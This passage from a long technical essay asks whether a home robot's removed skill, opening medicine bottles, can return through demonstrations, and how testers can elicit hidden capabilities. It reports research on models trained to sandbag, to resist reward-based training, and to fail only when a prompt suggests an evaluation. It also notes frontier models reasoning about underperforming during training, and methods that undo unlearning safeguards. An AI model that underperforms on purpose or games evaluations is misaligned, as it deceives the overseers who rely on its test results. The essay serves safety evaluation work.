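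The closest parallel to the bottle and the jar is a pair of drawer tasks. After Wang and colleagues removed "open the middle drawer" by subtraction, they also tested "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside". The original policy had succeeded at this in 17 of 20 attempts, but the edited policy succeeded in only 7. A policy edited with Gradient-Difference also succeeded in only 7, even though that method, like VLA-Forget, uses examples of retained tasks to limit the damage. Its average was still 88%, because it succeeded in at least 16 of 20 attempts at each of the other eight tasks. A test of the home robot should therefore report results for jam jars separately.

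Retraining without data on the middle drawer did better. The new policy succeeded at the top-drawer task in 18 of 20 attempts and failed all 20 attempts at the middle drawer. Leaving medicine bottles out of the training data might likewise produce a robot that can open jam jars but not medicine bottles. But this policy had learned only nine tasks, and a robot trained on thousands of hours of household video would have many more movements to combine. Wang and colleagues also did not measure how quickly the retrained policy could learn to open the middle drawer.

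## Why a removed skill can return through a demonstration

Retraining a robot's policy without any recordings of medicine bottles is the most thorough way to remove its ability to open them, but the robot may still regain that ability. If it can learn from its context, someone can show it how to open a bottle after the sale.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about language models and distinguishes two reasons for unlearning. If a person wants their data out of a model for privacy, retraining without the data solves the problem. If the developer wants to stop the model from doing something dangerous, such as helping to build a bomb, the paper argues that even perfect unlearning is not enough.

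In the paper's example, a model has six basic concepts, called axioms: ears, eyes, tails, big, striped and galloping. It combines these into larger concepts, called theorems. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer forbids any reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so those have to stay. A user can then write in the prompt that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

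Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. The term covers knowledge that the developer removed and knowledge that the model never had. If M is the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning and X̂ the forbidden questions, ununlearning means that

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

The paper makes an argument but reports no experiment. It also acknowledges that a description alone is not always enough to do a task perfectly, which is a bigger problem for robots than for a model reasoning about tigers.

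### The argument for a robot

In the home robot's kitchen, the medicine bottle is the tiger and the jam jar is the zebra. The robot needs to grip, twist and press for other tasks, so the developer can only remove the combination of pressing and twisting. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Perfect unlearning would leave the robot like one that had never trained on opening medicine bottles.
2. A robot that has never trained on a task can sometimes do it after one demonstration, as HOST did.
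3. A robot in a home will encounter demonstrations of people opening medicine bottles.

If all three are true, removing the skill does not by itself keep the bottle closed. Let θ_N be the weights of a robot that never trained on the skill, and let v be a video of somebody opening a bottle. The restriction can hold at approval, with P(F | θ_N, c) ≤ ε, and still fail later because

P(F | θ_N, c + v) > ε.

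The robot doesn't have to be good at the task for this to happen. If ε is 1%, a robot that opens the bottle in one of 20 attempts after seeing the video has broken the restriction.

### Models that never read the material

The best test of this argument so far used language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to exclude material related to biological weapons. The models trained on the filtered text never had the knowledge, so a poor unlearning method cannot explain the results.

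The researchers compiled a list of technical terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

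The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also used a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. EleutherAI's accompanying blog post, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that the best filters brought scores close to random guessing without a notable loss of other knowledge.

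The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of scientific text that the filter had removed. The models' scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training failed much sooner, and some failed even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models. EleutherAI describes this as resistance rather than robustness, because a filtered model would eventually learn what it had missed if given enough good data.

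Supplying the knowledge in the prompt was far more effective than further training, which had not closed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP-Bio after ten thousand steps. The researchers used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the models received only the question, and the filtered ones did little better than chance. In the open-book version, they also received the abstract, which contained the answer, and the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

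The open-book test is easier than the case Shumailov and colleagues had in mind, where a model works out something dangerous from a definition. In the test, the model only has to find the answer in the abstract it is given. The result therefore shows that a model can use knowledge it never learned, but not how far it can reason with that knowledge.

One defence, circuit breaking, did work on the open-book questions. This training scrambles a model's internal activity on a chosen topic and tries to leave the rest unchanged. It made models less likely to give the right answer even when the prompt contained it. But every defence, including filtering and circuit breaking together, failed when fine-tuning was combined with supplying the abstract. A robot that stores videos and also updates its weights in the home could face the same combination.

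O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who controls access to a model could use this weakness by supplying the missing knowledge only to trusted users. The developer of the home robot could sell every household a robot that lacks the skill and send a video of the medicine bottle only to customers with arthritis. The developer would not have to train a separate policy for each group, but would have to keep the video out of the other homes.

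### More precise filters

Other work on filtering has mostly tried to make it more precise or harder to undo. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline and preserved its useful abilities. DETER, by Glarou and Jaggi, made removed knowledge much harder to restore by fine-tuning, but a prompt can supply that knowledge without changing the weights.

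*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. It reports that models can learn a capability from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Household video probably has the same problem. An hour of cooking footage may include four seconds of someone opening a medicine bottle, and a developer who filters whole recordings must either discard the cooking or keep the bottle opening. Cutting only those four seconds would solve this if software could find them.

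### When unlearning does more than forget

A model that has unlearned a skill could be less likely to pick it up from a demonstration than a model that never learned it, although the robot argument assumes that the two are at best alike. Unlearning methods often penalize a model for producing the forbidden material, and this can also make the model worse at using such material when it appears in the prompt.

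In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) taught two language models about invented authors, then used six methods to remove what the models had learned about some of them. They then asked about those authors with the answer included in the prompt. On the smaller model, every method made the answers worse, by between 15.5% and 100%. One prompt included the fact that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. A model unlearned with one method answered Tokyo, and a model unlearned with another produced a string of nonsense. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could mostly use an answer given in the prompt, but several of these unlearned models could not.

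Peng and colleagues regard this as a fault, because they are concerned with privacy and copyright, where a user may legitimately supply the removed information. To correct it, they added a term to the training loss that measures how far the new model's answers differ from the original's when the context c contains the fact:

KL( p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_original(· | q, c) ),

where q is the question and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For one method, this raised the score with the answer in the prompt from 0.00 to 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the answer in the prompt, the score was still only 0.01. Whether a removed fact can return through the context therefore depends partly on what the developer trains for.

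The developer of the home robot would want the opposite result, a robot that ignores videos of medicine bottles but still follows videos of jam jars. This may be possible, but the robot would then have learned to withhold a skill it still has, rather than lacking the skill. Ordinary updates to its weights might therefore gradually undo the restriction, as they do with refusals in language models.

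Indirect hints in the context seem less effective than the answer itself. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) applied five unlearning methods to two language models and put other questions, with their answers, before each forbidden question. In biology, four of the methods mostly kept accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The fifth, ELM, was much weaker on one of the models, where accuracy rose from 27% to 56% when ordinary school and college biology questions came first, not far from the original model's 66%.

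However, low scores did not mean the knowledge was gone. Diamant and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the model's weights to search for a string of text to put before the question. Against one unlearning method, the attack raised accuracy from 27% to 62%, compared with 69% for the original model. Unlearning also damaged harmless knowledge close to the forbidden topic. One edited model lost only about one percentage point on a broad test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on safe questions in advanced biology fell from 98% to 47%.

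Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, claim to have a method that resists reintroduction through the context better than retraining does. LUNAR changes what happens inside a language model when it receives a question about removed data. The researchers first compute

r = (average activity on questions the model declines or cannot answer) − (average activity on the questions to forget).

The next step is to train a single layer so that each forbidden question produces its old activity plus r, while the activity on other questions stays the same. When asked for the date of a contract it should have forgotten, the model trained this way replied that it could not determine the date, while a model retrained without the contract made one up.

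Shen and colleagues agree with Shumailov and colleagues that users can reintroduce knowledge to a retrained model. They argue that LUNAR does better because it disrupts the model's ability to generalise around the forgotten data. The four attacks in their robustness study skip the edited layers, subtract r again, round the weights to four bits and reword the question. The largest overlap with the correct answers after any of these was about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good evidence that the edit is hard to reverse in those ways. But none of the attacks puts the forgotten fact in the prompt, so the claim that LUNAR does better when users reintroduce knowledge is still untested.

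LUNAR is also closer to withholding a skill than to removing it, since it redirects the model towards a response it already has. A robot version might make the robot respond to the sight of a medicine bottle as it does when it doesn't know what to do. That would be much safer than a method that makes the robot's output nonsensical. Nonsense text can be harmless, but random arm movements next to a glass bottle could hurt someone.

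Active suppression can therefore block a skill even when someone demonstrates it, which retraining does not do. But it may also impair similar tasks, and in *Deep Ignorance*, harmless fine-tuning could undo the safeguard that blocked open-book answers.

### What one demonstration can supply

HOST's results support the claim that, after one demonstration, a robot can do a task it never trained on, but they don't show how much of the skill came from the demonstration. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, using a policy that receives one recording of a task, including the movements. In their simulated experiments, they controlled exactly which tasks the policy had trained on.

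One of these experiments resembles the tiger and zebra example. The robot had to pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in one of nine places. Its training covered most of the combinations but left out ten, although it had practised every part of those ten in other tasks. On the missing combinations, a demonstration raised success by 13.2% compared with a written instruction. In a harder version, where the robot had to join two familiar actions in a sequence it had never practised, a demonstration raised success by up to 20.8%.

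Adapting to the new sequences became harder when the researchers also left out tasks that began with the first action already done. For the medicine bottle, the developer could similarly also remove recordings of closely related situations, such as a gripper resting on a childproof cap or a bottle with its cap half off. This would probably help, but it would remove more useful data from the training set.

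The number of different tasks mattered more than the number of recordings of each one. With up to 2,000 training drawings, the policy could copy a new drawing from one demonstration, and its error in simulation was 80.7% lower than that of a policy that saw only the finished picture. With just three ways of folding laundry, the policy was worse at following a demonstration than a written instruction. It made one of the folds correctly in 15 of 25 attempts with a demonstration and in all 25 with an instruction. Removing one skill from a robot that knows hundreds of tasks barely reduces the variety of tasks it has learned, so it should learn from demonstrations about as well as before. A robot built for a few tasks would be harder to teach this way.

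The strongest objection is that a video leaves out information a robot may need. When Patel and colleagues removed the movements from the demonstration, the policy became worse at fine adjustments. A video of the medicine bottle would omit the robot's movements and the downward force, so a robot retrained without medicine bottles might follow the video and still fail to press hard enough. This may be the best reason to expect removal to work for this skill. It would not apply to a skill that is easy to see, such as turning the knob of a gas stove.

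The developer can also control which demonstrations reach the policy, for example by storing only approved videos. The woman would still take her pill in front of the camera, but the robot would keep nothing from it. The bottle then stays closed because of the filter, and removing the skill is only a second barrier. Shumailov and colleagues expect such filters to be imperfect as well, because whether information is dangerous can depend on what else the model has learned. A video of someone pressing a soap dispenser is harmless for nearly every robot to learn from, but it might help a robot open the bottle if it can already twist a cap.

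### From facts to dexterity

Most of the evidence that removed knowledge returns through the context is about facts. There are arguments both for a physical skill being harder to bring back and for it being easier.

An open-book question gives a language model the complete answer as text it can copy. A robot has to convert a video of human hands into movements of its own gripper, and it has to get nearly all of them right, since a cap turned without enough downward pressure stays on. Robots have also had far less training in following demonstrations than language models have had in reading text and answering questions about it. The open-book result may therefore overstate how well a video would restore a skill today, and the gap should narrow as robots get better at following videos.

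A removed skill might return more easily in a robot than in a language model, partly because the training data is easier to get. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be a serious obstacle for anyone trying to restore weapons-related knowledge, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But anyone with a phone and a bottle of painkillers can film themselves opening a childproof cap. A robot can also correct its own mistakes, because it can detect that the cap is still on and press harder, while a language model usually gets no feedback when it gives a wrong answer about a virus.

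The information the robot lacks may even be printed on the bottle. Many childproof caps carry an instruction to push down and turn, and a policy built on a vision-language model might be able to read it even if the developer had removed every recording of a bottle being opened. The robot would still need to connect those words with movements it already knows, which is the same kind of combination as forming the concept of a tiger from "big", "striped" and "cat".

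O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that filtering works better for some kinds of behaviour than for others. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a developer can remove them. Filtering has been much less successful at preventing tendencies such as using toxic language, which don't require precise knowledge. Opening a childproof cap falls between these cases. Only a small share of household recordings should show a hand pressing and twisting a cap together, but gripping and twisting appear almost everywhere. Filtering could therefore remove the rare combination but leave the robot with most of the movements it needs to learn it. For an action like handing over a knife, there may be no rare movement to remove, because the robot already hands people spoons.

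### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have removed a skill from a robot that can follow demonstrations and then demonstrated that skill to it. Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues edited robot policies but did not give any edited policy a video to follow. Patel and colleagues tested demonstrations of tasks missing from the training data but did not remove any task from a trained policy.

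The experiment would need at least three versions of the same robot. The untouched version trains on all the data, including the data with medicine bottles. The edited version is a copy of the untouched one that then goes through unlearning. The never-trained version learns from the same data without the bottles. A fourth version would be useful as a control, with the same amount of extra training as the edited version but only on the data the robot is supposed to keep. Li and colleagues used this control, which separates the effect of unlearning from the effect of more training.

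With its weights fixed, each robot would try to open a medicine bottle after no video, after a video of someone opening a jam jar, and after a video of someone opening a medicine bottle. The jar video would show whether any video of a lid is enough to restore the skill. Repeating the test with a demonstration that includes recorded movements would show how much it matters that video lacks forces. The researchers should also test each robot on jam jars, because an edited robot that doesn't respond to any video of a lid has lost more than the forbidden skill.

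Suppose that neither the edited nor the never-trained robot opens the bottle without a video. Their success after the medicine-bottle video could then be read as follows:

| After the video of the medicine bottle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both robots still fail | The video does not supply enough for either robot, so removal holds against this demonstration |
| Both succeed about equally often | The skill returns even after ideal removal, and better unlearning would not prevent it |
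| The edited robot succeeds more often | The edit left part of the skill behind, and the video brought it out |
| The edited robot succeeds less often | The edit also suppresses learning from the video, and the next step is to test whether ordinary training undoes this |

Interpreting a failure requires a comparison with the untouched robot. If the untouched robot also can't open the bottle after watching the video, the bottle may be too hard for this gripper, and the experiment provides little evidence about removal.

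Whether the skill returns could also depend on which part of the policy is edited. Ranjan and Polyzou warn that changing only a policy's vision may stop it from recognising the sight that triggers an action but leave its tendency to perform the action in place. A video could then trigger the action in another way, for instance by showing the twist from an angle at which the bottle is hard to recognise. Researchers should therefore compare an edit to vision alone with one that also changes how the policy chooses actions.

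The experiment would need many attempts. *ICLR* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations in context, used three demonstrations of each new task in simulation and 50 starting arrangements for each, or 150 attempts per task for every model. If two robots each make n independent attempts and succeed about half the time, the smallest difference that a standard test would detect four times out of five is roughly

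2.8 × √(0.5 / n).

With 150 attempts per condition, the smallest difference in success rate that an experiment can reliably detect is about 16 percentage points. With 20, a common number for real robots, it is about 44 points, so a small experiment could easily miss an important difference. Attempts that share a demonstration are also not fully independent, so it is worth using several different videos.

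Training results vary by chance, so comparing against one robot never trained on the skill is not enough. Li and colleagues ranked each edited policy against a group of K retrained ones. If the edited policy is the most unusual, the test's p-value is 1/(K + 1), so they trained 19 policies to make that value 0.05. Doing the same with a policy of several billion parameters would be very expensive.

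A large model might also have seen the skill in its earlier training on images or video, so it would be hard to guarantee that the never-trained robot had never encountered it. Patel and colleagues' policy is a better place to start because it doesn't depend on a large pretrained robot model, and their benchmark already holds out ten combinations. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) similarly uses 45 kinds of task for training and holds out five, with 750 test attempts. Both studies already have a never-trained robot, but researchers would have to train a second robot on all the tasks, make it unlearn the held-out ones and give both robots the same demonstrations. These simulated tasks involve no childproof caps, so they would still need to test the role of force on a real robot.

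## Testing what a robot could be brought to do

A developer about to sell a home robot needs to know whether anyone could get it to open a medicine bottle. An ordinary performance test shows only what the robot does when asked. The tester says "open the medicine bottle" and counts how often the cap comes off. Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, with the best help a tester can give. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as recovering a model's true level of ability, whether the model was hiding that ability, which the paper calls sandbagging, or had performed badly for an innocent reason.

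### What counts as help

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A language model exhibits a capability if it does well on typical examples of the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French dictionary.

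This standard leaves out too much for a robot that learns by watching. A video of someone opening a medicine bottle can teach the robot part of the skill, and a person who takes a pill in the kitchen every morning gives it the same demonstration. A tester should therefore try helping the robot both with and without a video, and report the results separately. If the robot succeeds without a video, it already had the skill. If it succeeds only with one, it may have lacked part of the skill, but the restriction still fails.

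### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

A tester who fails to elicit a skill cannot tell whether the skill is absent or the method was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore used language models that they knew had the skills being tested. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the skills without the password.

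Fine-tuning on good answers worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single example often restored most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. Lower-quality examples from a weaker model often left performance far below the level reached with the password, however many the researchers used.

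A tester without good examples can reward the model for correct answers instead. A common method compares the reward Rᵢ for each attempt with the average R̄ for a group of attempts, and makes the attempt more or less likely in proportion to

Rᵢ − R̄.

If every attempt fails, all these differences are zero and the model learns nothing. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to resist this kind of training. The researchers trained a language model to write faulty code whenever a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Its code passed about 65% of test cases when the task had no such sign and 20% when it did. Training with rewards did not raise the lower score of the most strongly locked version, but about 100 steps of fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored its full performance.

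A robot could defeat reward-based training without any such preparation. If it opens a childproof cap once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success to learn from, so one good demonstration might teach it more than days of practice.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared methods for recovering hidden skills from two kinds of language model. One kind had a password lock, and the other had gone through circuit breaking, the training that blocked open-book answers in *Deep Ignorance*. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that prompting and fine-tuning could recover the skills in this benchmark, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, could not. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

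Le and colleagues then got a form of steering to work by setting one component of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of nudging the activity. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy. In a model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the setting passed a threshold and then rose sharply, so a tester who stopped just short of the threshold would have concluded that the method didn't work. The method failed on circuit-broken models, and it needs a few examples of the model's internal activity when it performs honestly, which a tester may not have.

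Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested several methods on the benchmark's two kinds of model. Attention heads are small components that pass information between parts of a text. The researchers' own method finds heads whose connections to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms, and retrains only those. The table gives accuracy after each method for two versions of the language model Mistral, a base version and one trained to follow instructions:

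| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Starting the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

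No method did best on all four models. On the password-locked, instruction-trained model, fine-tuning scored 18%, while giving five examples in the prompt scored 51%. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did far better than the examples. The fine-tuning results for the locked models varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence against a method that worked well for Greenblatt and colleagues, but they are a good reason to try several methods and report the highest score.

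### Wording, videos, tools and training

No published study appears to have hidden a skill in a robot policy and measured which methods recover it. The closest evidence comes from simulated robots that fail at a task under some conditions and do it easily under others.

The wording of an instruction can greatly change how often a robot succeeds at a task. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". If a developer had promised that this robot could not turn on a stove, and a tester ran 20 trials with the second wording, the tester would have about a two in three chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no successes.

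Watts and Cui also searched for the best wording of each task. A vision-language model proposed 16 versions, the researchers tried them on the robot, and the model used the scores to propose more, for three rounds. The older model π0 had a success rate 21 percentage points lower on tasks with nouns absent from its training instructions than on tasks with familiar nouns. The best wordings reduced this gap to 3 points. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so a tester who reports it should measure the winning wording again on arrangements of objects that were not used to choose it. The researchers did this, and the improvement held.

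Better-worded instructions may not be enough to bring out some skills. π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put a bowl on a cabinet, but it usually failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, built 20 simulated tasks of this kind, and π0 succeeded in 9% of trials. Li then recorded the model's internal activity during the familiar tasks and used the recordings to steer the model through the new tasks, shifting gradually from the first familiar task to the second. Success rose to 83% without retraining. The method may not work for a childproof cap, because the robot has to press and twist at the same time.

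Tests of a robot that learns in context must include demonstrations. HOST was built to learn from video, so a tester who gave it none would probably underestimate it badly. The videos should show several people, viewpoints and brands of bottle. The tester should also try demonstrations with recorded movements, which may convey some of the downward push that a camera misses.

The tester also has to check that the robot uses the videos, for instance by swapping in one of a different task, as Zhou and colleagues did. If a robot behaves the same way after a video of table wiping as after one of bottle opening, it is ignoring both, and the tester can't learn much from its failure about how it would do if it followed them. JEDI's context-following rate measures this for a policy as a whole. A world-action model's predicted images provide another clue. Huang and colleagues point out that a change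 in the prediction can show that the model has interpreted the task differently, though only a real attempt shows whether the robot can do it. If the images show the cap coming off but the gripper slips, the robot may only need a better gripper.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning does not reveal what a model could do with tools. To test whether a robot can open the medicine bottle, the tester could provide a rubber pad, a vise to hold the bottle, a gripper that can keep turning, and a general-purpose model that plans the attempt and tries again after a mistake. The score should depend only on whether the bottle opens. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1.5 sometimes turned a jar lid with two hands after training on examples that used only one hand.

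The test should also include a small amount of fine-tuning, since ten gradient steps raised GEN-1.5's success from 59% to 83%. If residents can train the robot themselves, the tester should train it at least as much as they could, for example with the five demonstrations and 30 minutes that NVIDIA used for GR00T 2. If only the developer can change the weights, fine-tuning can still substitute for a good video or wording that the tester failed to find. But it can also teach the model something new. In one of Taylor and colleagues' models, a single demonstration raised the score on a hacking test by about 35 points, while the password had raised it by only 13. The tester should therefore report results after fine-tuning separately.

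### How many failures are enough

Suppose the robot fails every trial. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still consistent with the failures, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table shows this limit for different numbers of trials, assuming that each takes two minutes:

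| Trials without a success | Highest rate still consistent with them | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 14% | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 299 | 1% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

Tests on real robots are usually at the top of this table. Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials of each new task with HOST, and Park and colleagues ran ten in each setting when they tested how well a humanoid robot followed human videos. In a setting with an unfamiliar drawer, the version trained with WATCH succeeded twice and a comparison version failed every time. But a robot with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time, so the two versions may have been equally capable. Such small samples matter little for research into average performance, but they would be a poor basis for promising that a robot cannot do something.

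Even 299 failures may not be enough for a household, where a small daily risk adds up over a year. Assuming one chance a day, the tester would need about 21,300 failures in a row to show that the yearly risk is below 5%. That would take a month of testing around the clock.

These figures apply only to one demonstration in one setting. If the tester divides 299 trials among ten videos and the robot always fails, the average rate over the ten is probably below 1%. However, each video gets only about 30 trials, so the rate for any one of them could still be as high as 9.5%. Testing every combination of ten wordings, ten videos and three grippers 299 times would take 89,700 trials, or about four months without a break. A more practical method would be to try many combinations a few times, look for near misses such as a cap that starts to turn, and spend most of the trials on those. The search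 by Watts and Cui worked much the same way.

The trials may not be independent either. Li and colleagues tested each of their robot policies from the same 20 starting positions, which made the comparison fairer. But they tested the policies one after another, and they warn that conditions may have drifted between sessions. If a worn gripper pad keeps slipping on the cap, 299 failures in one day could all have the same cause, and a new pad might change the result.

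### What a failed attempt is worth

If the robot opens a bottle once, that proves it can, at least in that setting, but failures don't prove that it can't, however many there are, because a wording or video that nobody has tried might work. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about prompts for language models. Ruling out every possibility would take a proof rather than more tests.

But one success does not prove that the robot exceeds the agreed level of risk. If that level is 1% per attempt, a robot exactly at the limit would open at least one bottle in 20 attempts about 18% of the time, and two or more about 1.7% of the time. After a single success, the tester should repeat the test many times under the same conditions before estimating the success rate.

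Failed attempts are still useful if the tester documents them well. If a tester has tried 50 videos, several grippers and an afternoon of fine-tuning without success, the developer has good reason to expect similar attempts in homes to fail too, because a resident with a phone has fewer resources. The developer needs a record of every wording, video, tool and training step, and of the exact version of the robot, so that people can judge whether a later attempt is similar.

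The demonstrations used in a test also have to be good. Greenblatt and colleagues criticise Anthropic's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities in its model Claude 3 because the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Their own results suggest that weak demonstrations can leave much of a skill hidden. Similarly, a test that used videos of people struggling with a cap would not show what a robot could learn by watching the woman who opens her bottle smoothly every morning.

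Testing a robot extensively with one kind of help doesn't necessarily show what it could do with another. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted long fine-tuning but could still use an answer given in the prompt. A tester who had fine-tuned a home robot for a week would therefore still have to show it a video to see whether it could learn from watching.

### Underperforming on purpose

Testing becomes harder if the model is trying to fail. Taylor and colleagues tested whether people could catch such models. One team prepared five language models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have. A second team had to identify which models were underperforming. It spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and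 wrongly flagged all three normal models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training on one correct demonstration of the test task brought out the full performance of both underperforming models, although the researchers established this for one of them only after the exercise. The training also improved some of the honest models, which made it hard to tell which models had been hiding ability. That difficulty matters less for the medicine bottle, since the developer mainly wants to know whether the robot can open it. But if the robot hid one skill, the rest of its test results would also be in doubt. Demonstrations of tasks on which a model was not underperforming did not reliably help, so the home robot's tester should demonstrate opening medicine bottles and not just jam jars.

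The researchers had trained these models to underperform, so the results do not show that models do so on their own. Jang and colleagues also examined leading language models that had not been trained to underperform. Once they had enough information about their training, some explicitly reasoned about underperforming during it. They did so more often when they found the information while working on a task than when the prompt included it. The researchers concluded that the models were limited less by their ability to reason about such a strategy than by their inclination to act on it.

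Most robot policies learn to copy movements, and there is little reason to think they could plan to fail a test. The risk seems greater when a general-purpose language model directs the robot, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of the earlier experiments. A company could also train a robot to fail the tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators.

Training could also accidentally produce a robot that fails at a task only when tested. Taylor and colleagues warn that shallow unlearning can unintentionally hide a model's skill instead of removing it. The trigger that brings the skill back can be more complex than a password. Le and colleagues trained a small language model to answer wrongly whenever its prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy was 85% on ordinary prompts and 4% on evaluation prompts, even when the evaluation prompts used wording it had not encountered in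 training. Similarly, if all the scenes that taught the home robot to leave medicine bottles closed came from one laboratory, it might leave them closed there but open them in a real kitchen.

One possible check is to add a little random noise to the model's weights. Noise shouldn't improve a model that lacks a skill, but it temporarily improved some of Jang and colleagues' locked models. But it recovered little or nothing from the password-locked models tested by Le and colleagues and by Niyigaba and colleagues, so a robot that doesn't improve could still have the skill. A more direct check is to repeat the trials in ordinary homes, with the robot's usual cameras and no visible test equipment, and compare the results with those from the laboratory.

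## Limits enforced outside the learned model

All these tests try to establish what a policy could be made to do, which is hard to know and may change with the next video. A developer can block an action from outside the policy without knowing this. The developer can restrict which recordings the robot learns from, which of the policy's proposed movements it carries out, or what the arm and gripper can physically do.

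### Controlling what the robot learns from

Restricting who can add demonstrations, as *JEDI* recommends, would stop a visitor from adding a video of a medicine bottle to the robot's library. It would do less about the people who live or work with the robot. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a study in which people choose their own household tasks and demonstrate them to a robot in a realistic home. A carer who hands out tablets every day has a good reason to teach the robot about medicine bottles and would very likely have permission. The restriction wouldn't apply to the woman who takes her pill in the kitchen, because she isn't adding anything to the library. A policy with a 30-second memory, like GEN-1.5, receives her movements in its ordinary camera images, and they are still in its context if somebody makes a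 request straight afterwards.

The developer could also screen each clip before the robot stores it. Robot developers already screen demonstrations, but for quality. *AXIS* (2026), a system for collecting demonstrations over the web, rejects recordings with missing data, physically implausible jumps or an unfinished task. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) estimates the probability of success at each moment of a demonstration and keeps it if the average is high enough. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) cuts the mistakes out of demonstrations by untrained users and keeps the good parts. A smooth recording of someone opening a medicine bottle would presumably pass all of these checks, and *GiB* might even improve a clumsy one by removing the mistakes.

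*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) comes closer to checking content. Its method looks for demonstrations whose written instruction doesn't match the movement, so it might catch a clip labelled "open the jam" that shows a medicine bottle. On a real robot, removing the flagged demonstrations raised average success from 73.8% to 78.8%, but the robot then placed objects successfully only 40% of the time, which the researchers link to the loss of data. Correcting the labels instead raised the average to 90.0%. If the aim were to keep the robot from opening medicine bottles, correcting the label would be the wrong repair, because the robot would still learn from the clip.

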